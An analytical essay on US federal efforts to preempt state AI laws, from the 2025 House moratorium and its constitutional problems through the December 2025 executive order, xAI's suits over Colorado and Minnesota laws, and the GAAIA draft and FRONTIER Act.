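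Hester and Marcus were right about Colorado's AI Act and about bills like SB 1047 that would make AI companies liable for catastrophes. In *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, Ellen Goodman (2025), a law professor at Rutgers, identified a further loss. She pointed out that Thierer's original plan for a learning period would have let states require transparency, whereas the House text listed "documentation" among the requirements that states could not impose on AI.

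Supporters of the moratorium replied that general laws would still protect the public. David Rubenstein, a constitutional law professor at Washburn University, explained in Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* why that might not be enough. Families and others have sued chatbot developers under general liability law over suicides and violence. The developers answer that product liability law does not apply because a chatbot is a service, and that they owe no duty of care to users who turn to it for therapy. If courts accept these defenses, a state would need an AI-specific law to close the gap, and a moratorium that exempts only general laws would forbid one. Courts may reject the defenses, but a state that could not legislate would have to wait for their rulings.

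### The Tenth Amendment

Hester and Marcus thought the moratorium probably violated the Tenth Amendment, mainly because of how much state authority it would displace. But the amendment reserves to the states or the people only the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government, and the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Farlow concluded in *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* that this power clearly covers a moratorium on state AI laws.

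Goodman was less sure, and found it hard to see how interstate commerce is involved when Tennessee wants to regulate a Tennessee company that makes educational AI for the state's schools. But the House text might not have applied to that company at all, because it covered only AI "entered into interstate commerce." Even if it did, the Supreme Court has long allowed Congress to regulate local activity that, taken together across the country, substantially affects the national market. The constitutional objection to the moratorium's breadth is therefore weak, though the policy objection is serious.

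A harder objection concerns how Congress uses its power. Under the anticommandeering rule, it can regulate people and businesses but cannot give orders to state governments. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court applied the rule to a law that made states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress instructed or take ownership of it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it struck down a requirement that local police run background checks on handgun buyers.

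In *Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018), the Supreme Court extended the rule from commands to prohibitions. A federal statute barred states from authorizing sports gambling, and New Jersey had partly repealed its own gambling ban. The statute's defenders argued that Congress may prohibit state action even if it may not command it. The Court called this distinction "empty" and compared the statute to placing federal officers in state legislatures with authority to stop members from voting.

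The moratorium's wording, that no state "may enforce" its AI laws, looks like the same kind of order, but many valid preemption clauses are worded similarly. The Court therefore set two requirements for preemption. Congress must be using a power the Constitution gives it, and the provision must be "best read as one that regulates private actors." A federal law can meet the second requirement by restricting private parties or giving them rights.

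In *Moratoria After Murphy*, Yale law student Jared Riggs explained how the Court applied this test to the Airline Deregulation Act. That act also forbids states to "enact or enforce" certain laws, but the Court read it as giving airlines a federal right to operate free of those laws. The sports gambling statute gave no private party such a right.

The dispute is whether a ban on enforcement can create a right without a federal rule to support it. Rubenstein argued that it cannot in Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025). The airlines' right was part of a comprehensive federal scheme for aviation, whereas no federal framework governs the development and sale of AI. Nothing in the moratorium's text regulated private conduct. Rubenstein's best point is that almost any ban on state law benefits someone, so if that incidental benefit counted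 as a federal right, Congress could turn any forbidden order to the states into valid preemption. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment study *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, likewise read the Court as requiring a federal scheme that regulates private conduct.

Riggs answered that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because the accompanying federal rules were too limited. If Congress set labeling rules for drugs, preempted the states' rules, and later repealed its own, it would be odd for the repeal to turn the surviving clause into an unconstitutional order to the states. Courts also strike down some state laws under the dormant Commerce Clause when Congress has not acted, as the Supreme Court did with an Illinois rule on truck mudflaps. Riggs inferred that Congress must be able to do the same by statute.

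Riggs also considered a ban on only new state laws. California could then keep an older law against students using AI to write essays, while Montana could not pass the same law. The objection is that students would have no uniform national right to use AI for essays. Riggs replied that the right can be a right not to be subject to a certain kind of law, rather than a right to do anything in particular. The Constitution similarly protects believers from laws that single out religion but not from speed limits. The House text mostly avoided the problem of unequal rights because it covered both old and new laws.

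Riggs has the better argument, because the moratorium resembles the airline statute more than the gambling one. The gambling statute freed no one, since it made states keep restrictions on casinos and bettors, while the moratorium would have freed AI companies from state restrictions. Riggs's theory is weakest where a state regulates itself. Goodman mentioned a Texas bill that would make state agencies disclose their use of AI, and a federal ban on enforcing that duty would not obviously give any private party a right.

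Congress could also fix most of the defect that Rubenstein saw. Riggs suggested giving every person immunity from civil liability under the affected state laws, which would make the private right explicit. The Tenth Amendment therefore offered grounds to challenge the House text in court, but it provides little lasting protection for state AI laws. Riggs still thought broad preemption without a federal standard was a bad idea.

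The Senate's version raised a separate issue by tying the moratorium to broadband money. Rubenstein accepted that Congress can offer states money for their cooperation if the conditions are not coercive. The Republican lawmakers' Tenth Amendment objection therefore depended on whether states could really refuse the money and whether refusing it would have exempted them from the ban.

### Rubenstein's democratic argument

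Rubenstein had defended the states' role a year earlier without claiming that preemption was unconstitutional. In the Lawfare podcast episode *David Rubenstein, Dean Ball, and Alan Rozenshtein on AI Federalism*, Ball, Frazier and colleagues (2024) debated SB 1047 and the wider question of who should make AI policy. Rubenstein thought that who made the decisions would affect what was decided and when.

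Ball and Rozenshtein objected that California would be choosing for the whole country. Rubenstein responded that state laws can be more democratic than a national one. One party controlled both the governorship and the legislature in 40 states, so those states could pass laws that a divided Congress could not. If Republican and Democratic states each chose their own rules, more people might get the rules they wanted than under a national law that half the country disliked. Rubenstein described this outcome as likely but expressly did not call it better.

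This argument works better for rules whose effects stay mostly within one state than for rules on building models that everyone uses. Ball and Rozenshtein were largely willing to leave the first kind alone. Rozenshtein accepted California's limits on car emissions, although they affect the national car market, because smog harms Californians directly. He thought a bioweapon, by contrast, posed no problem specific to California. Rubenstein thought California had enough at stake, since the major companies are there and the bill addressed damage there.

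Rubenstein valued SB 1047 because the real chance that it would pass had started a national debate that Congress alone would not have produced. Rozenshtein replied that so much outside interest showed how far the bill's effects would reach. As an example of what the debate revealed, Rubenstein's later article for Just Security says that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google opposed binding rules on their frontier models after expressing support for government oversight in congressional hearings.

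Rubenstein also predicted on the podcast that Congress would not block states from regulating AI safety without replacing their rules, because its members answer to voters in the states. The House passed such a measure within a year, but the Senate rejected it.

Helen Toner's position is harder to establish. Her entry on the reading list for the first Scaling Laws episode is an essay, *Unresolved debates about the future of AI*, and Lawfare's summary of the episode does not attribute a view on preemption to any individual guest.

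### Bullock's case for dividing authority gradually

Bullock's Lawfare article of November 2025 accepts that frontier AI development is largely a matter of interstate commerce and that the federal government would ideally be its main regulator. But Bullock argues that no one can work out in advance which rules for a new technology should come from Washington and which from the states. Bullock therefore wants Congress to preempt narrow categories of state law over a period of years, in response to problems as they appear.

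Airline deregulation shows that even a famous preemption statute can be narrow. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, governments had decades of experience with air travel. Congress barred state rules on "rates, routes, or services" because it had decided that competition would serve passengers better. States kept their laws on lost luggage, airport zoning, pilot licenses and driving an airplane on a public highway. Bullock argued that a ban on every state law regulating airplanes would have been unthinkable, yet the AI moratorium was that broad.

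Airport noise shows why timing matters when dividing authority between the federal government and the states. It concerns both interstate travel and the people who live near a runway, so each level of government has a claim to regulate it. No one could have divided that authority sensibly a few years after the invention of the airplane, because large airports and jet engines did not exist. Courts, legislatures and federal agencies settled the division later, as the problem developed.

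Electricity followed a similar course. Power first reached American homes in the 1880s, when plants could be no more than a few miles from their customers, and cities did most of the regulating. States began to take over in 1907. Alternating current let companies send power much farther, including across state lines, and courts struck down state rules on interstate sales. Congress responded with the Federal Power Act of 1935, which gave a federal commission authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. Bullock wrote that if Congress had imposed something like the moratorium in electricity's early years, the federal government would have had to license electricians and decide which towns should bury their power lines.

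Bullock found the same pattern in railroads, telecommunications, the internet and nuclear power. Nuclear power fits less well, because Congress created a federal commission that promoted and regulated it from early on. But that federal regulation also means nuclear power is no precedent for the moratorium.

Fu and Phillips-Robins reached similar conclusions from other cases, which also show how state laws can lead to a national standard. California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. Carmakers opposed federal standards until New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered limits of their own. In 1967 Congress overrode state emission rules but let California seek a waiver. Congress can also move quickly against a single state. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President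 Obama signed a statute replacing it with a much weaker federal standard. By then about half the states had similar proposals pending, and most experts saw no added risk in the food.

As of September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins saw no comparable emergency in AI. They thought the case for federal rules was strongest for model development, starting with national security risks and perhaps transparency. They also warned supporters of preemption that a single federal regulator can slow an industry more than the states would, a criticism others have made of the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

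Bullock drew four recommendations from this history:

- Congress should preempt only as much as it regulates. If it protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required frontier developers to be transparent, it could displace state laws on those subjects, such as the matching parts of California's SB 53. It should not use the same bill to displace state laws on self-driving cars.
- Congress should choose fairly narrow categories of state law that it already understands, which Bullock thought Ball's proposal came closest to doing.
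- If Congress wants neither level of government to regulate a subject, it should decide so openly, as it did with airline fares. The moratorium's supporters mostly promised federal rules later. Bullock thought that displacing state laws first would leave Congress with less incentive to keep the promise.
- Preemption should leave room for later adjustment, which is why Bullock preferred short time limits. Three years before the article appeared, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT.

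### The risk of waiting

Bullock's approach lets some bad state laws take effect, as Bullock acknowledged. This is the best argument for preempting early, since a bad rule can lock an industry in, and a polarized Congress may find it harder to correct state laws one by one than Congress did in the twentieth century. Bullock replied that bad laws create support for preempting them. Colorado's act had created such support before it took effect.

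The history of privacy law weakens that reply. On the 2024 podcast, Rubenstein recalled that industry had fought a comprehensive federal privacy law for years, so California and then other states passed their own. Those states then refused to accept a federal law with weaker protections, and the dispute over preemption helped defeat the latest bipartisan bill. State laws can therefore make a national standard harder to pass. Rubenstein concluded that AI companies should want Congress to legislate early. Fu and Phillips-Robins sensibly put the best time for preemption after conflicting laws begin to multiply but before they become entrenched, though that moment is easier to recognize afterward.

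A federal ban can become entrenched too, as the ban on internet access taxes did. Companies already free of state rules also have less reason to accept federal ones in exchange. Bullock added that a long period without rules could provoke harsher regulation later if AI causes serious harm. A state can amend or delay a law that works badly, as Colorado did, but under the moratorium only Congress could have restored the states' power to act. The risk of entrenchment is a good reason to preempt a costly rule on model development before other states copy it, but it is also a reason to oppose a ten-year ban that covers nearly every use of AI.

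## Attempts to override state laws since the vote

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on November 19 that Republicans in Congress were again promoting language to stop states from enforcing AI laws, less than five months after the Senate's 99–1 vote. The lawmakers considered adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, recalled on Scaling Laws that the attempt failed.

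The Byrd Rule does not apply to the defense bill, so the procedural contortions that the Center for American Progress blamed for the July vote cannot fully explain the moratorium's failure. But supporters now needed Democratic votes in the Senate, because the defense bill, unlike the July bill, was not a reconciliation bill.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. An executive order instructs federal officials, but it is not a statute and cannot displace state law by itself. Bullock (2025) pointed out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that this one did not claim to. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but only with authority from Congress.

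Trump instead gave officials several tasks:

- The attorney general would form an AI Litigation Task Force to sue over state AI laws that the attorney general considers unlawful.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. It would also withhold some BEAD broadband money from states with laws on the list, while other agencies looked for grants they could withhold.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a transparency standard that overrides state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain how its ban on deceptive practices might override certain state laws.
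- White House advisers would recommend a preemption statute to Congress. The recommendation could not target state child safety laws, but that limit did not apply to the lawsuits or the grants.

Bullock thought the threat to grants could affect state legislation more than anything else in the order. It covered an estimated $21 billion or more in BEAD money that states had planned to spend on things other than building networks. Cruz's final version of the moratorium had put conditions on only $500 million in new money. Bullock quoted two commentators, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who had observed during the moratorium fight that small conservative states need BEAD money, while California and New York can afford to refuse it. The threat is therefore weakest against the two states whose frontier AI laws have been most influential. Its legal basis is also weaker than that of Cruz's condition,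 which Congress would have written into a statute. Trump could tell the Commerce Department to withhold money only as far as existing law allows.

Trump suggested two theories for the task force's lawsuits. One was that existing federal regulations preempt some state AI laws. Bullock doubted that this theory would apply to many of the laws Trump disliked, because there was little federal regulation of AI for them to conflict with. The other was that some state AI laws violate the dormant Commerce Clause. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued in September 2025 that some do, because they burden interstate commerce too heavily.

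*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes it hard to win a case on the Commerce Clause theory. The Supreme Court's majority held that state laws generally do not violate the clause unless they purposely favor local businesses over out-of-state ones. Even supporters of the theory usually concede that the AI laws they dislike treat all developers alike.

They rely instead on *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970), which *Ross* did not overrule. Under *Pike*, a court can strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Arizona rule in *Pike* required growers to pack their cantaloupes in the state, and the state's only interest was to promote its own growers. The Court expressly distinguished that rule from safety legislation. To strike down New York's RAISE Act, a judge would have to decide that the act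 does too little for safety to justify its burden on interstate commerce. Bullock expected judges to leave that decision to legislators. Frazier's argument about the cost of separate training runs would not help such a challenge much, because the RAISE Act, like SB 53, mainly requires disclosure.

Bullock did think the theory could defeat some state AI laws, such as one that burdened out-of-state developers and exempted local ones.

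### Two Scaling Laws episodes

Frazier and Rozenshtein discussed the order in a rapid-response episode of Scaling Laws with Jakub Kraus, then a Tarbell fellow at Lawfare. They also covered the split between Silicon Valley Republicans and MAGA populists, and the administration's decision to let Nvidia export H200 chips to China.

The hosts returned to the order in a review of 2025 that ran on Lawfare's daily podcast feed on January 9, 2026. Their guests were Chilson and James Maroney, the Connecticut state senator who had signed the legislators' letter against the moratorium. Rozenshtein asked why Congress had done so little about AI. He was more inclined to see tacit approval of the deregulated status quo than dysfunction, which many people blame. Chilson agreed and noted that Congress had acted where it saw a clear problem, as with nonconsensual deepfake pornography.

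Ball and Rozenshtein had made a similar argument for preemption in 2024, when they suggested that Congress's inaction on models might have been a choice not to regulate them. On Scaling Laws, by which time Congress had passed up preemption twice, Rozenshtein acknowledged that the argument also works against preemption, since Congress had not found state laws troublesome enough to preempt.

Maroney thought Congress was treating AI as it had treated other technology. Congress passed its last comprehensive privacy law in 1998, before social media and the iPhone. That law protects children online, and states have since passed their own privacy laws. Maroney said members of both parties want to do something about AI but cannot agree on what.

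Rozenshtein said the order might alienate people in Congress and the states whose help a real preemption statute would need. Chilson, citing the history of privacy negotiations, thought this would make little difference because such statutes are hard to pass anyway. None of them saw a clean party divide. Maroney's Democratic governor had blocked some of his legislation, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had publicly opposed the order.

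Rozenshtein predicted that in 2026 the White House effort would "almost entirely fail." He said that courts would block the funding restrictions, Commerce Clause suits would go "essentially nowhere," and industry would learn to live with more state laws. Maroney expected states to pass narrower bills, especially on chatbots.

### The suits over Colorado's and Minnesota's laws

The Justice Department has joined one private challenge to a state AI law and supported another. Elon Musk's company xAI brought both.

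In the first case, xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to block Colorado's AI Act before it took effect on June 30. The Justice Department intervened later that month. This was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The department did not say at the time whether the case was part of the task force's work, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

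The government's complaint relied on the Equal Protection Clause, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. It alleged that the act compels and authorizes discrimination by race, sex and religion. In its announcement, the Justice Department objected that the act requires companies to guard against discriminatory algorithms but exempts those that advance "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination." This theory threatens far fewer laws than the Commerce Clause theory would, because it doesn't obviously apply to a statute like SB 53.

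No judge ruled on the suit. The state agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court decided a motion to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On May 14, Governor Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements," as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The suit may have sped up the rewrite, but the legislature had already delayed the original act, and Polis had worried about it since signing it.

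The second case concerns a Minnesota law against "nudification," the use of AI to make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge also found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state" (quoted in Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). xAI has appealed. Because the judge relied largely on xAI's delay, the ruling is little guide to how the First Amendment argument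 would fare against a similar law elsewhere.

The administration's other efforts have not displaced any state law by themselves. On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The framework has no legal force unless Congress enacts it. On July 1, the FTC voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. As of November 29, Broadband Breakfast still considered it an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

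Despite the order, states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump signed it, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). So far, Rozenshtein's prediction about the courts has held up well.

### GAAIA and its federal rules

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA). The draft was 269 pages long, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Obernolte had supported the moratorium, while Trahan had favored more oversight of AI. She wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April, had persuaded her to back the bill.

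Critics of the moratorium had argued from the start that Congress was offering nothing in return for the state laws it would block. GAAIA did offer a lot in return. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a Lawfare article published in July, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but concluded that as written it would do more harm than good because it preempted too much state law.

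Under the draft, frontier developers would publish the methods they use to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, release safety information with each new model, and report serious incidents. Private auditors would regularly evaluate whether a company's precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, would become a separate agency with $100 million a year and the power to license the auditors.

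California, New York and Illinois already had similar laws, but Bullock argued that a federal agency could make the requirements work better. Under California's SB 53, xAI can comply with a cursory document that reveals little about how the company manages risk. GAAIA would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for such documents. Illinois requires audits but lets each company hire and pay its own auditor, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. CAISI could write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke an auditor's license.

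GAAIA would thus supply the federal regulator that Ball and Rozenshtein's argument from capacity had lacked. But Bullock found gaps in the draft. It did not make clear what would happen to a company that hired an auditor and then ignored the findings. It also protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, although lawful research could be dangerous too. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

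### How courts would read "specifically regulating"

In exchange, GAAIA would block for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Development includes training a model, fine-tuning it, and deciding before release whether it is safe enough to deploy. The draft exempts generally applicable laws and "post-deployment activities."

No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so Bullock compared it with similar wording. It is narrower than "relating to," which can cover any law with a connection to the subject. But it is probably broader than "expressly regulates," the phrase used in the federal law on spam email. That phrase covers only state laws that explicitly name the subject. Bullock expected courts to consider what a state law does in practice, regardless of its stated subject.

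*National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) shows how that approach works. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate, and California banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. The Supreme Court struck down the ban as applied to slaughterhouses because it "functions as a command" to them. If a state could escape preemption by regulating sales, it could impose almost any rule on slaughterhouses.

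GAAIA would override SB 53 under either reading, because SB 53 directly regulates how developers evaluate catastrophic risks. Californians would still keep much of its protection, since GAAIA repeats some of its transparency rules almost word for word. Bullock considered that a reasonable trade. The main loss would be California's power to strengthen the rules during the three years.

A children's chatbot law is a harder case. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act applies to the companies that operate chatbots, so on its face it regulates deployment. But a court might treat it as regulating development if an operator could realistically comply only by changing how it trains or fine-tunes the model. A state law requiring chatbots to remind children every hour that they are talking to a machine would probably survive, because an operator could add the reminder without changing the model. A rule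 that a chatbot must never encourage self-harm is more likely to be blocked, because filters may not catch every harmful reply and the operator might have to retrain the model. GAAIA contains no child safety rules to replace a law that it blocks.

Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly block parts of a Texas AI law, including its ban on developing systems to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as Colorado's replacement act. He was more concerned about laws that states had not yet written. As AI becomes more capable, states may want to regulate risks that few people took seriously in 2026, and Congress might leave an inadequate framework in place.

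Supporters answered that the preemption was narrower than this. Some commentators read the clause as covering only the California, New York and Illinois safety laws and future laws like them. Bullock replied that if Obernolte and Trahan agreed with that reading, they could amend the text to make it clear, and many opponents would drop their objections. The sponsors presented the draft as a clear national framework that would address AI's dangers without hindering innovation.

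Opposition came from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In a story carried by ArcaMax, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the GAAIA draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a "federal ceiling." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption.

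### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then turned the safety provisions into a separate bill with narrower preemption. They introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas the bill itself regulates: disclosure about catastrophic risks, third-party audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting.

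The new text settles most of the doubts about the chatbot law. It expressly lets states enforce laws that protect minors from harms caused by AI systems, even if those laws apply to developers. Texas's ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material would also remain enforceable.

SB 53 would still be at risk because the bill forbids states to "enforce" the laws it covers, although the word "new" could suggest that it spares obligations already in force. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets. California's attorney general could instead help enforce the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

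The FRONTIER Act follows Bullock's advice to preempt only what Congress regulates. But Section 9 gives no end date, despite his preference for short time limits. GAAIA's preemption would have lasted three years.

The bill also responds to an episode that Bullock had cited in arguing for federal legislation. On June 12, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock objected that officials had improvised under laws not written for AI and given Anthropic no due process. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the order would expire unless renewed, and the developer could challenge it in court.

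The sponsors made their case in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted uniform safety standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork." Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed that the bill would cover only a handful of companies and leave startups alone, though the state laws it would displace are largely limited in the same way. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but wanted a bill that could pass before the end of the year.

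### After the midterm elections

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, a Lawfare article of December 7 written with Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thought a federal standard was possible. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published the day after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted that Congress would pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, in the first few months of 2027.

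On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption," under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal bill does, Broadband Breakfast reported. California could then strengthen SB 53, which would meet Carson's objection to a federal ceiling. But companies could again face different requirements in different states, which Obernolte and the AI industry largely wanted preemption to prevent. Courts or regulators would also have to decide which of two laws is more protective when, for example, one requires more frequent audits and the other gives auditors more access.

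Trump could still veto such a bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expected the threat of a veto to favor light regulation. Hashim thought the scale of the Republican defeat might persuade Trump to sign a stronger bill. He calculated that if Democrats held 56 Senate seats, they would need only four Republicans to end debate. But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators if all vote.
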